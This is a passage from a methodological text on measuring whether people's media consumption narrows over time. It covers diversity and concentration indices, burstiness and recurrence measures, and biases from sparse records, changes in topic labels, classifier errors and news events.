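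Park's news-app audit seems to show the opposite. Among users with at least ten clicks, clicks and recommendations had almost the same normalised entropy (a gap of 0.010) when the recommendation lists were shortened to match the number of clicks. In a core group with fuller records, however, clicks had an HHI 0.082 higher than the recommendations and a top share 0.069 higher. These results come from different groups of users, so by themselves they don't show that dominance detects a kind of narrowing that diversity misses.

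However, the two groups of users differed, and the entropy gap was larger (0.032) among all users with at least five clicks. Park also normalised entropy by log S, where S is the number of categories present in each sample. Entropy normalised this way can fail to reflect the loss of whole categories, while HHI does reflect it, so some of the disagreement may come from the normalisation.

Adding a diversity term to a dominance term therefore largely counts the concentration of the shares twice. When the two terms disagree, the sum hides the disagreement. Suppose a researcher adds one minus normalised entropy to HHI, without rescaling. When someone goes from B to C, one minus normalised entropy rises by 0.029 and HHI falls by 0.125, so the sum falls, indicating less narrowing, even though the entropy term indicates more.

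Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this. Two measures whose orders are far apart, such as the number of topics viewed and the top share, also differ more in what they measure than entropy and HHI do. The number of topics shows how many a person still sees, and the top share shows how much of their viewing the leading topic takes up. However, a single stray view can change the number of topics.

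### The Gini coefficient

Researchers also borrow the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality. It compares the shares of every pair of topics:

G = (1/2K) Σ_i Σ_j |p_i − p_j|

G is 0 when all K topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when one topic out of many accounts for all consumption. It can mislead badly because its value depends on which topics K includes.

If K includes only the topics a person viewed, G measures how evenly they divided their attention, but not how many topics they viewed. Someone with one topic, two equal topics or twenty equal topics gets 0. If a person starts with history B and then gives up everything except the leading topic, G falls from 0.45 to 0, which looks like a move towards perfect balance. This version is suitable for measuring balance alone, which is how Leydesdorff uses it, but not for measuring narrowing.

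If K includes every available topic, G reflects the topics that a person never views. Over ten topics, G is 0 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, so it ranks C as more concentrated than B, as entropy does but HHI does not. But G then depends on the length of the topic list. C's five equal topics give 0.50 on a list of ten and 0.98 on a list of 300, while their HHI is 0.20 in both cases.

Gini values for most people also cluster near 1 when the list of topics is long. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* computed Gini over 58 news topics, rescaled so that a reader with a single topic scores 1. The average was 0.953 for readers with ordinary search and 0.940 for those who also received AI-written answers. These averages differ by only 0.013, yet the average effective number of topics, exp(H), was 21% higher in the second group (5.55 versus 4.58).

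The Rosenbluth/Hall–Tideman index corrects Gini's neglect of numbers. Adajar and colleagues give it as

RHT = 1/(K(1 − G))

For n equally consumed topics, RHT equals 1/n, as HHI does, and adding topics with a share of zero doesn't change it. It is 0.10 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.20 for C. RHT therefore ranks C as more concentrated than B, which differs from HHI's ranking even though both indices are designed to measure concentration. RHT weights each share by its rank instead of its size, which gives B's small topics more influence than they have in HHI.

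Such disagreements seem uncommon among industries. Adajar and colleagues cite a 1967 comparison by Marshall Hall and Nicolaus Tideman, who ranked 446 American industries by concentration ratio, HHI and RHT. The rank correlation between any two measures was above 0.9, but for 23 industries the RHT ranking differed from one of the other two by more than 90 places.

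## Recurrence measures and the return of a topic over time

Diversity and dominance indices are computed from topic shares, which do not depend on when a person viewed each item. Suppose one person watches a chess video every evening for two weeks, while another watches seven on the first day, seven on the last day and none in between. If their video counts for every other topic match, only a measure that uses viewing times can distinguish the two patterns.

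### Burstiness

The most common measure of timing, burstiness, starts from the gaps between consecutive views of one topic. With μ as the mean gap and σ as the standard deviation of the gaps, it is

B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

*Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) introduced the burstiness parameter B to compare signals as different as emails and earthquakes. B is −1 when all gaps between views are equal and approaches 1 when a few gaps are vastly longer than the rest. It is 0 when views occur at random at a constant rate, because the gaps then follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

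If the first person always watches at 8 pm, the 14 views leave 13 gaps of exactly 24 hours. Then σ = 0 and B = −1. Suppose the second person starts at 8 pm on both days and watches the seven videos a minute apart. Twelve gaps then last one minute and one lasts 18,714 minutes, or almost 13 days. The mean is 1,440 minutes and the standard deviation is 4,986, so

B = (4,986 − 1,440)/(4,986 + 1,440) = 0.55

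The mean gap is about one day in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the spread.

Most human activity is bursty. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) reports a burstiness (B) of 0.914 for a Wikipedia editor with about 1.1 million edits. Using a related index, Goh and Barabási found strong clustering in emails, phone calls and library loans, but almost none in the spacing of a given letter in *David Copperfield*.

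The burstiness parameter B depends on the lengths of the gaps but not on their order. Suppose a person's visits to a topic are separated by seven gaps of an hour and six of two days. B is the same whether short and long gaps alternate or all the short ones come first, although in the second case the person returns less often later on. Goh and Barabási therefore added a memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next. It is −1 when the gaps alternate and 0.85 when the short ones come first.

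### Habit or binge

The formula does not show which of the two chess viewers is more worrying. Regular return could be the warning sign, because the topic has gained a fixed place in the person's day, or clustering could be, because a long run of videos suggests that the person found it hard to stop. Both patterns can also be harmless. A daily language lesson is regular, and someone who needs a washing machine may watch twenty reviews in an afternoon and never watch another. A score that includes burstiness must still either add or subtract it. The fixation score of Wang and colleagues subtracts it, which makes regular return the warning sign.

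In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,590 TikTok users about six signs of addiction, such as withdrawal and relapse, and whether they considered themselves addicted. They then analysed the viewing histories that 107 of these users donated. Users whom the survey classed as highly likely to be addicted returned to the app every four to five hours on average, compared with every nine hours for those classed as less likely. Sessions were similar in length, at about eight and a half minutes for the first group and eight for the second.

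This is weak evidence that frequent return is a better sign of a problem than long sittings. The moderately addicted group returned as often as the highly addicted one, and a classifier based mainly on viewing time and session patterns missed more than half of the highly addicted users. The study also measured how often people returned to TikTok, rather than how evenly spaced their returns were or whether they returned to a particular topic. Someone who returns every four hours on average could have a positive, negative or zero B.

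A third viewer might do both, watching seven chess videos, a minute apart, on each of the 14 evenings. They would watch seven times as much as each of the other two and would stand out under both views of the warning signs. Yet their B is 0.43, between the other two viewers' values, because the formula mixes the short gaps within a sitting with the long gaps between sittings.

Separating the two kinds of gap solves this problem. Karsai and Jo describe the "bursty train", a run of events in which no gap exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, the daily viewer has 14 trains of one video, the second person has two trains of seven, and the third has 14 trains of seven. The number of trains measures how often a person returns, and their size measures how long they stay. These counts depend on the limit. Yang and colleagues set theirs at 181 seconds, the length at which a gap in their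 data was equally likely to be viewing or a break. *The Effect of Content Consumption Format on Reconsumption* (Safarpour, 2024) uses a looser definition, counting two or more episodes watched at a time as bingeing.

### What distorts burstiness

**Few views.** The 0.55 in the example looks moderate, but it is practically the highest value that 13 gaps allow. With m gaps, the ratio r = σ/μ cannot exceed √(m − 1), so B cannot exceed

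(√(m − 1) − 1)/(√(m − 1) + 1)

This ceiling is 0.55 for 13 gaps and 0.82 for 100. Three views leave two gaps, for which B is never above 0, and two views leave a single gap, for which B is always −1. B can therefore rise simply because someone watches more of a topic. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, proposed a corrected measure:

A = (√(m + 1) r − √(m − 1))/((√(m + 1) − 2) r + √(m − 1))

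The corrected measure is −1 for equal gaps, 0 when r has the value expected of random events, and 1 when r is at its maximum, regardless of the number of gaps. The correction leaves the daily viewer at −1 and raises the value for the person with two sittings from 0.55 to 1.00. In a year of tweets from about 5.5 million American accounts, Kim and Jo found that B had a clear upper limit among accounts with few tweets, and that the correction removed this limit. The correction cannot remove noise, so a value based on two gaps is still unreliable.

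Stadlan, Birkett and Rife (2026), in *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives*, found in simulations that B was still too low on average with more than 1,000 observations. They propose comparing percentiles of the gaps instead:

T = (q₉₉ − q₅₀)/(q₇₅ − q₅₀)

Random events have a T of 5.64, and the index is (T/5.64 − 1)/(T/5.64 + 1). The index was close to its true value with at least about 100 observations, but few topics in a personal history have that many views. It also fails when most gaps between views are equally short. For both people who watch chess in sittings, the median and 75th percentile gaps are one minute, so calculating T would require dividing by zero.

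A seven-day window is too short to contain a gap of 13 days. In the first week, the person with two sittings has seven views a minute apart, so all the gaps are equal and B is −1. The last week gives the same result. Weekly values of B therefore don't distinguish this person from the daily viewer.

Sleep creates long gaps between visits to a topic even if a person has no particular pattern of interest. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and opens a topic at random, once an hour on average, has a B of about 0.23 instead of the 0 expected without sleep. In *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication*, Jo, Karsai and colleagues (2011) removed daily and weekly cycles from the call records of 5.2 million people. They replaced clock time with a time that runs fast in the hours when people usually call and slowly when they do not, so that a night adds little to a gap. B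 fell from 0.202 to 0.174 for a user with 200 calls, and by almost half, from 0.469 to 0.254, for one with 3,197. They conclude that burstiness is not only a product of these cycles.

The adjustment can also overcorrect. If the assumed cycle is as long as the record, every gap becomes equal and B is −1 for everyone. Estimating a person's daily rhythm from everything they view is therefore safer than estimating it from the few views of one topic.

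A topic may look bursty only because the person uses the platform in bursts. Suppose someone opens an app on the first and last day of a two-week period and watches 70 videos each time, at one a minute. Every tenth video is about chess. In clock time, the chess views have a B of 0.55. If the gaps are counted in videos instead, chess returns exactly every ten videos, and B is −1. Jo, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *Contextual analysis framework for bursty dynamics*, call counting by items the ordinal time-frame. In their model, very long gaps between views of a topic can come from pauses in all activity, from the topic's absence while the person is active, or from both. Comparing B in clock time with B in items helps to distinguish these causes.

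**Averaging over topics.** Giving each person a single value of B requires combining topics, and the method can reverse the result. Suppose a person has 100 views of one topic, with a B of 0.6, and two views of each of twenty others. Each of the twenty has a B of −1 because two views leave only one gap. The plain average is −0.92, which suggests near-perfect regularity, while the average weighted by views is 0.14. Pooling the gaps from all topics before computing B can instead inflate it. If a person returns to one topic every day for 90 days and to another every 30 days, each has a B of −1, but the pooled gaps have a B of 0.45. Pooling gaps across people can also raise B. Among phone users with 200 calls each, the 2011 study found an average B of 0.204, but 0.256 for their pooled gaps. A researcher can avoid both problems by reporting B separately for each topic with enough views.

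### Streaks, returns and repeats

A streak is a run of consecutive items on one topic, or of consecutive days with at least one view of it. The mean streak in items is

n_k / (number of runs of topic k)

Two people can both have history C, with 20 views in each of five topics, but watch in different orders. The mean streak is 20 if one watches each topic in a single block, and 1 if the other rotates through the topics. A random order would give about 1/(1 − p_k), or 1.25. Streaks are easy to explain but fragile, since one missed day in the middle splits a 14-day streak into streaks of six and seven days. The Washington Post's measure of how long a topic persists in a feed applies a similar idea to exposure.

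The return probability shows whether a topic comes back after an absence. For a gap of g days it is

h(g) = (gaps of exactly g days)/(gaps of at least g days)

where the denominator leaves out any gap that the end of the record cuts off before day g. If h(g) is constant, the length of the absence makes no difference. If it falls, the topic is less likely to return the longer it has been away.

| | Daily viewer | Two sittings | Sitting every evening |
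|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 14 | 14 | 98 |
| B | −1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Corrected B | −1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Trains | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Views per train | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Longest streak in days | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Return probability after one day, h(1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A high return probability can reflect stable tastes rather than an effect of one view on the next. *The statistical relationship between product life cycle and repeat purchase behavior* (2009), a study of convenience-store customers, found that one rice ball made up 2.6% of purchases overall, but 40.8% of purchases by customers who had bought it the time before. Much of that difference could come from stable tastes. If 5.2% of customers chose the product at random half of the time and the others never did, its overall share would also be 2.6%, and the repeat probability would be 50%. The right comparison for a person's return probability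 is therefore that person's own topic share, not the population average.

The share of repeats is the fraction of a day's views whose topic also appeared in the previous k days. *Characterizing and Predicting Repeat Food Consumption Behavior for Just-in-Time Interventions* (2019) applies a similar measure to food diaries with k = 7, because people's choices depended heavily on what they had eaten the previous week. Shorter windows generally lower the share, since fewer foods can count as repeats. The measure works best with fine categories such as channels or individual songs, because with only ten broad topics nearly every view is a repeat.

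### Routines in the sequence of topics

The measures so far follow one topic at a time. The entropy rate describes the whole sequence by measuring the uncertainty that remains about the next topic given all the previous ones. If H(L) is the entropy of blocks of L consecutive items, the entropy rate is the limit of H(L)/L as L grows. Someone who strictly alternates between football and cooking has an ordinary entropy of 1 bit. But only two blocks of each length are possible, one starting with football and one with cooking, so H(L) stays at 1 bit while L grows, and the entropy rate is 0.

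Long blocks are too rare in real histories to count directly. Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability*, therefore used an estimate based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a sequence by finding passages that occurred earlier. In its usual form, the estimate is

S = n log₂ n / Σ Λ_i

where n is the length of the sequence and Λ_i is the length of the shortest passage starting at item i that has not appeared before. The more a person repeats earlier sequences, the longer these passages become and the lower S is.

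The study covered a month of browsing by 2,148 German internet users. Estimates of S stabilized at about 100 steps, so the study excluded 693 users with shorter sequences. For the rest, S was far below the entropy that ignores order, which indicates that they followed routines. From S, the researchers calculated that no algorithm could predict which website a user would be on in the next minute more than 85% of the time on average. Much of this predictability came from people staying on the same site. When consecutive minutes on one site counted as a single visit, the limit fell to 60% or 70%, depending on how the researchers built the sequence.

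A low entropy rate indicates that consumption is routine, but not that it is narrow. Someone who goes through the ten topics of history A in a fixed order has an entropy rate of 0 and the highest possible diversity.

Recurrence quantification analysis separates two forms of routine, staying on a topic and repeating a sequence. It began with physical measurements, but *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2018) explains that it works for any sequence of categories. The researcher draws a square grid with the history along both sides and marks the cell (i, j) if items i and j have the same topic. As *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) illustrates, repeated cycles produce diagonal lines and long stays produce solid squares. *Energy Disaggregation for SMEs using Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2018) gives the main measures,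 which leave out the central diagonal, where each item meets itself:

- The recurrence rate is the number of marked cells divided by N(N − 1), where N is the number of items.
- Determinism is the share of marked cells that lie on diagonal lines.
- Laminarity is the share of marked cells that lie on vertical lines.

The recurrence rate does not depend on when topics recur. For topics, it equals Σ n_k(n_k − 1)/(N(N − 1)), the probability that two different randomly chosen items share a topic, which is almost the same as HHI. For history C, the recurrence rate is 0.19 regardless of the order of the items, and HHI is 0.20. Determinism is close to 1 for both solid blocks and a strict rotation, because both contain repeated sequences. Laminarity distinguishes them, since it is close to 1 for the blocks and 0 for the rotation.

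### Models of repeat consumption

A model can also test why people return to something. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, studied records that included YouTube views, Wikipedia clicks and visits to places, and asked which previously consumed item a person would choose next. In their quality model, each item e has a fixed score s(e), and people choose items in proportion to their scores. The order of the history plays no role. In the recency model, a person copies an earlier choice, and the weight w depends on how many steps ago it was:

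P(x_i = e) = Σ_{j<i} I(x_j = e) w(i − j) / Σ_{j<i} w(i − j)

Here I is 1 if the earlier item was e and 0 otherwise. The model also applies to topics. Suppose someone's last four views were football, football, cooking and gardening, in that order, and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, going back from the latest. The weights add up to 2.083, so the probability is 0.48 for gardening, 0.24 for cooking and 0.28 for football, although football made up half the views. A third model multiplies each weight by the item's score.

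The combined model predicted best on every data set, but the recency model came close and beat the quality model. To check for recency without a model, the researchers also simulated a small memory that holds k items and counted how often the next item was already in it. They then repeated this with the same history in random order. Shuffling preserves each item's share of the history, so any difference must come from the order. People's histories showed clear recency, while the letters in Shakespeare's works did not. The same shuffling test would work for any measure in this section that depends on order.

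These models explain choices among things a person already knows, but not the discovery of new topics, so they cannot show by themselves whether someone's range is shrinking. The fitted weights can still describe how a person returns to familiar things. If the weights fall steeply for older items, the person mostly follows whatever they watched last, and if they are nearly flat, the person draws on long-standing interests.

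Researchers disagree about whether people tire of what they repeatedly consume. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence of satiation in their data, whereas *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) assumes that satiation grows with repetition. The gaps between returns to an item often lengthen before a person abandons it for good, but *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* reproduces this pattern with a model that contains no boredom. Looking only at the period just before a person gave up an item selects for stretches in which returns happened to be rare. Lengthening gaps before a topic disappears are therefore not enough to show that the person was losing interest in it.

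## When a change in the numbers comes from the data and not the person

A person's diversity can appear to fall even if their habits have not changed. This can happen when the record contains fewer items than before or captures a different activity, when the topic labels have changed, or when the period includes an event that everyone follows.

### Sparse records

Suppose someone chooses videos all year with the shares of history A, ten topics at 0.10 each. They watch 200 videos in March and 20 in April. With 20 views, the topics are very unlikely to come up exactly twice each. Some may come up four times and others not at all, and this unevenness lowers entropy and raises HHI.

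The size of the error follows from the variance of the observed shares. If the N views are independent draws, the observed share of topic k is correct on average and has a variance of p_k(1 − p_k)/N. The average of a squared number is its squared average plus its variance, so the average observed HHI is

Σ p_k² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/N = HHI + (1 − HHI)/N

For entropy, the error comes from the curvature of −p ln p, whose second derivative is −1/p. In a Taylor expansion around the true share, the first-order term averages zero and the second-order term averages

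½ × (−1/p_k) × p_k(1 − p_k)/N = −(1 − p_k)/2N

Adding this up over S topics gives −(S − 1)/2N, so April's entropy is about 0.23 nats too low. This formula leaves out smaller terms, and the full shortfall is 0.26 nats. The HHI formula is exact and gives 0.145 for April instead of 0.10. In March, the errors are only 0.02 nats for entropy and 0.0045 for HHI. The effective number of topics, exp(H), thus falls from 9.8 in March to 7.7 in April, although the person's tastes are the same.

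The April figure correctly describes the 20 videos the person watched, but it is an inaccurate estimate of how they tend to choose videos, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

The error is larger if views come in runs. If a feed shows videos in blocks of five on the same topic, 20 views contain only four independent draws. The average HHI is then 0.10 + 0.90/4 = 0.325, which is the value for history B.

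According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, sample size strongly affects the number of species in a sample, moderately affects Shannon diversity and only weakly affects Simpson diversity, which is based on HHI. This order holds when there are many rare species, but it reverses for history A, which has no rare topics. The table compares A with the earlier example of one topic at 55% and ninety at 0.5% each.

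| Measure | A, true value | A, from 20 views | Ninety small topics, true value | Ninety small topics, from 20 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics viewed | 10 | 8.8 | 91 | 9.6 |
| exp(H) | 10 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 1/HHI | 10 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Sparse records may explain a finding in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed 10,000 volunteers for a week, computed the fraction of all categories that each had seen, and compared it with the median user's. The "filter bubble ratio" rose steadily among people who watched fewer than three videos a day and stayed stable among the rest. The researchers infer from this that engaged users do not necessarily have limited preferences. But someone who watches two videos a day can see at most 14 categories in a week, while the average volunteer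 had about 100 interactions. If the counts accumulate over the week, light viewers fall further behind every day even if everyone has the same tastes.

### Correcting for the number of views

*Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (2023) gives a simple correction for HHI, Simpson's own estimator from 1949, which has the same formula as the recurrence rate. Computed from the observed HHI, it is (N × HHI − 1)/(N − 1), which turns April's 0.145 back into 0.10. The correction is right only on average. For 20 views of history A, the standard deviation is 0.022, so a single month could easily give 0.08 or 0.12.

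Entropy is harder to correct. The Miller–Madow estimator adds (K − 1)/2N to the observed entropy, where K is the number of topics with a share above zero. This works well when views greatly outnumber topics. The history with ninety small topics, however, has a true value of 15.1 effective topics, while samples of 20 views give an average of 5.1. The correction raises this average to 49 if the researcher knows that there are 91 topics, and to about 6.4 if the researcher counts only the topics that appeared in the sample.

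*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that uncorrected entropy is reliable in the worst case only if observations far outnumber categories. It cites a proof that the Miller–Madow correction does not remove this requirement. Wang and colleagues used 300 topics, so a week of 200 views would average less than one view per topic. In a test on neural networks, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found that Miller–Madow gave impossible negative values when data were very sparse, while more elaborate corrections failed "silently".

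The choice of entropy estimator can change published results. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, compared six estimators and repeated two studies of grammatical gender. One had measured how strongly nouns are associated with the adjectives that describe them, by subtracting one entropy from another. With a better estimator, the association in Spanish fell from 20.5% of its possible maximum to 10.5%. The original study had therefore exaggerated the effect, though it remained statistically significant in five of seven languages. For very small samples, they recommend an estimator by Chao and Shen that allows for categories the sample missed.

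Count matching does not require an accurate correction. The researcher draws 20 of the 200 March videos at random, computes the index, repeats this many times and compares the average with April's value. Both figures are then too low by about the same amount, so the false difference largely disappears.

Samples of equal size may not be equally complete, however, as *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* points out for plant surveys. With 20 views, the topics that appear account for 99% of the person's underlying consumption in history C but only 88% in A. A change from A to C halves the number of topics, but the average number seen in 20 views from each period falls only 44%, from 8.8 to 4.9. Matching the number of views can therefore understate real narrowing. Ecologists instead cut each sample to the same estimated coverage,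 which is the share of the whole community that belongs to the observed species.

Shuffling, which Anderson and colleagues used to detect recency, can also test whether a decline is larger than chance would produce. The researcher randomly reassigns the person's videos to the existing viewing times and recomputes the change between the first and last windows, perhaps a thousand times. Each window keeps its number of views, so the shuffled histories reproduce any decline caused only by fewer recorded views. If videos come in runs, shuffling whole sessions is better, because shuffling single videos breaks up the runs and makes the baseline too even.

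### Which activity the record captures

Park's Preference-Exposure-Consumption audit shows how much the result depends on which record a researcher uses. It separates the interests users state, the articles a news app recommends to them and the articles they click. The logs cover January to June 2026 and contain 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

Stated interests were a poor substitute for clicks. A user's most-clicked category was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, but the figure was still 62% when Park shuffled the lists of interests between users, because many people choose the same popular categories.

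Recommendations were far more diverse than clicks. With all users pooled, normalised category entropy was 0.835 for recommendations and 0.540 for clicks, and the largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. A researcher who used recommendation logs for one half-year and click logs for the next could therefore report a large narrowing even if neither recommendations nor clicks had changed.

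Much of the gap in entropy between clicks and recommendations came from the number of items. The average user's entropy was 0.288 lower for clicks than for recommendations, but most users had many more recommendations than clicks. Park therefore matched the counts, using 300 random samples from each user's recommendations. The gap was then 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.054) among the 284 users with at least five clicks, and 0.010 among those with at least ten. The publisher gap, 0.274 before matching, was not robust either.

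The gap falls from 0.288 to 0.032 partly because the two figures cover different users, and not only because of count matching. Park gives an entropy of zero to anyone whose clicks all fall in one category, which includes everyone with a single click. These users widen the first gap, and the five-click threshold removes many of them from the second.

The HHI gap was more persistent. In the core group of 251 users, it was still 0.082 after count matching, with an interval from 0.064 to 0.101. If anything, count matching should shrink this gap, since it multiplies the expected difference in HHI by 1 − 1/N, or 0.8 for a user with five clicks. But clicks may come in runs, for example when someone reads several articles about one event, and random samples from six months of recommendations break up such runs, which would inflate the gap. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence that users clicked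 more narrowly than the app recommended, but it does not measure change over time.

A history reconstructed from likes may also look much narrower than what the person read. In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a copy of a social media site and showed participants in Britain and the United States a politically balanced feed for two minutes. Each post was cut off after about 100 characters. Clicking "Read more" counted as attention, and liking or sharing counted as engagement. When a participant's politics were one standard deviation further to the right, their odds of expanding a right-leaning rather than a left-leaning post were about 8% higher. Their odds of liking or sharing one were almost twice as high. The study measured political slant, not topics, and the gap between attention and engagement could be smaller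 on real platforms, where partisan cues may be more obvious.

The relationship between layers can also change over time. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) found that people liked a growing percentage of videos the longer they used TikTok, while the percentage they watched to the end barely changed. A person's record of likes therefore includes a larger share of the videos they watch as the years pass, which can make their consumption seem to broaden.

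Records can also have gaps. Masood and colleagues found that TikTok's lists of likes and shares were incomplete, and they could retrieve data for only about 70% of the videos in each browsing history, partly because some had been deleted. Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, examine a related problem in web tracking, which often misses some of the devices and browsers a person uses. If someone switches to watching cooking videos on an untracked tablet, cooking disappears from their record even though they still watch it.

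### Where one topic ends and another begins

Merging two topics with shares a and b raises HHI by 2ab and lowers entropy, and splitting a topic does the opposite. A platform that reorganises its categories can therefore suddenly change every user's HHI and entropy. The table shows history B with its original ten topics, with the nine small topics merged into three groups, and with the leading topic split into five equal parts.

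| Measure | Original | Small topics merged | Leading topic split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| exp(H) | 5.35 | 3.26 | 12.96 |
| Normalised entropy, H / log K | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.971 |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.083 |
| Top share | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Gini | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Splitting topics makes the person look broader on every measure. Merging topics makes them look narrower by exp(H) and HHI but broader by normalised entropy and Gini. Normalised entropy rises because merging lowers the maximum possible entropy from log 10 to log 4, and the entropy itself falls by a smaller proportion. Timing measures change as well. If someone watches bread videos every Monday and cake videos every Thursday, each topic has a burstiness of −1. If the two topics are merged into "baking", the gaps alternate between three and four days, and burstiness is −0.75.

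Even with fixed labels, the direction of change can depend on how fine the labels are. Kakiuchi, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity*, studied 891 viewers of AbemaTV, a Japanese streaming service that had no recommender system at the time. They compared ten programmes each viewer watched soon after joining with the last ten in the data. The average distance between programmes fell from 0.506 to 0.475, which suggests narrowing. Entropy over 20 clusters of programmes rose from 0.381 to 0.436, which suggests broadening, but this rise shrank as they used more clusters. They conclude that people explored more areas while becoming more selective within each.

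The way the study selected viewers may also explain the rise. All of them joined on days when AbemaTV showed matches of a star player of shogi, or Japanese chess. The researchers left out the day each viewer joined and the next ten programmes, but some viewers may still have been watching mostly shogi when the first measurement began.

Two sources can also look alike under coarse labels but different under fine ones. Döring and Bießmann (2026), in *Global Crises and National Policies*, sorted millions of German-language news articles and tweets into 56 political categories, grouped into seven domains. During the pandemic, newspapers and Twitter had similar shares for each domain but differed markedly in the individual categories. A study of narrowing should therefore report its results at several levels of categories. Shang and colleagues' data set allows this because it assigns videos to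 37 broad, 281 intermediate and 382 fine categories.

### Labelling errors

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which push labels in no particular direction, from systematic ones. Random errors make consumption look broader. If a fraction ε of items gets a label picked at random from K topics, the observed shares are (1 − ε)p_k + ε/K, and

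observed HHI = 1/K + (1 − ε)²(HHI − 1/K)

With ε = 0.20, history B has an HHI of 0.244 instead of 0.325. If a better classifier then reduces ε to 0.05, HHI rises to 0.303, and the person's consumption appears to have narrowed when only the labels have improved. Researchers who update a classifier should therefore relabel the entire history with the new version.

Systematic labeling errors can make a person's viewing look narrower or broader than it is. If a model labels half of all gardening videos as cooking, someone who watches both equally appears to spend 75% of their time on cooking. Small topics are especially prone to false labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if a category makes up 0.1% of items and the model wrongly assigns 0.1% of other items to it, about half of the items it finds are false. A count of topics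 viewed may then include several that the person never watched.

A highly accurate classifier can still produce false findings. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested a classifier of toxic comments that was 92% accurate. Its labels produced a small negative relationship between toxicity and likes that did not appear with human labels. Of 48 studies they reviewed that used such classifiers, only one reported correcting for errors.

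The usual correction requires a sample labelled by people. Suppose the model recognises a topic in a fraction r of the items that belong to it and wrongly reports it in a fraction f of the others. The observed share is q = rp + f(1 − p), so the true share is

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings with an r − f of 0.719, so an observed difference of five percentage points became seven after correction. A study of change must estimate r and f separately for each period, because the model may classify newer videos less accurately. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that correction methods that reduced false findings also raised the risk of missing real effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply combining human and model labels.

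Researchers can also test how much error would change a result. Barrie and colleagues changed the political labels of posts in simulations, and the difference between reading and engagement persisted with about 40% of the labels wrong.

### Windows and outside events

Shorter windows contain fewer views, so HHI has more sampling error. For someone with the shares of history A who watches five videos a day, HHI is on average 0.006 too high in a 28-day window and 0.026 too high in a seven-day window. *PersonaAct* (2026), an audit of short-video platforms with artificial users, avoids unequal counts by using windows of 50 videos instead of a fixed number of days. But one person may watch 50 videos in an afternoon and another in a month, so the windows may not cover comparable periods.

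The calendar can also change the numbers. Song (2016), in *Chartbeat Study*, analysed visits to about 700 websites in November and December 2015 and found daily and weekly cycles in the number of pages people visited, as well as lower diversity at Thanksgiving and Christmas. Weekly cycles do not distort comparisons between seven-day windows, which always contain each day of the week once, but they can distort comparisons between ten-day windows, which may contain one weekend or two.

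Major news can narrow what people read for a while. Song found that the entropy of traffic to news pages dropped for several hours after the Paris attacks and the San Bernardino shooting and recovered over the next few days. It did not drop noticeably around the presidential debates. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (Pinto, Albanese and colleagues, 2018) tracked Google searches on seven political topics in Argentina in 2017. Normalised entropy, which had a median of 0.73, fell sharply on the days of the primary and general elections. Döring and Bießmann found that one domain, "Freedom and Democracy", reached almost 45% of political tweets around Germany's 2021 federal election and then quickly collapsed.

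These figures all describe groups, so they do not show how much any one reader narrowed. If ten people who each follow a different topic all switch to the election, the group's entropy falls to zero, but each of them still reads about one topic. A person's reading narrows only if the event displaces other topics in it. That narrowing is real, but it is weak evidence about the recommender system or any lasting change in the person's interests.

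Comparing a person with other users in the same week helps separate changes in the person from changes in the data. Suppose someone falls from eight effective topics to four during an election week, while the median user falls from eight to five. The person keeps 50% of their earlier number and the median user keeps 62.5%, so the person has fallen 20% relative to the median user (1 − 0.50/0.625). If this gap remains after the election, the election is unlikely to explain it.

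The comparison should use the size of the difference, not just whether someone is below the median. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) counts a simulated user as inside a filter bubble if they encountered fewer categories than the median user in the same window. By this rule, up to half of the users are in a bubble in any window, and the proportion need not change even if everyone loses half of their categories. Subtracting the common trend has a similar problem, because it removes the entire effect of an algorithm change that narrows every feed equally.

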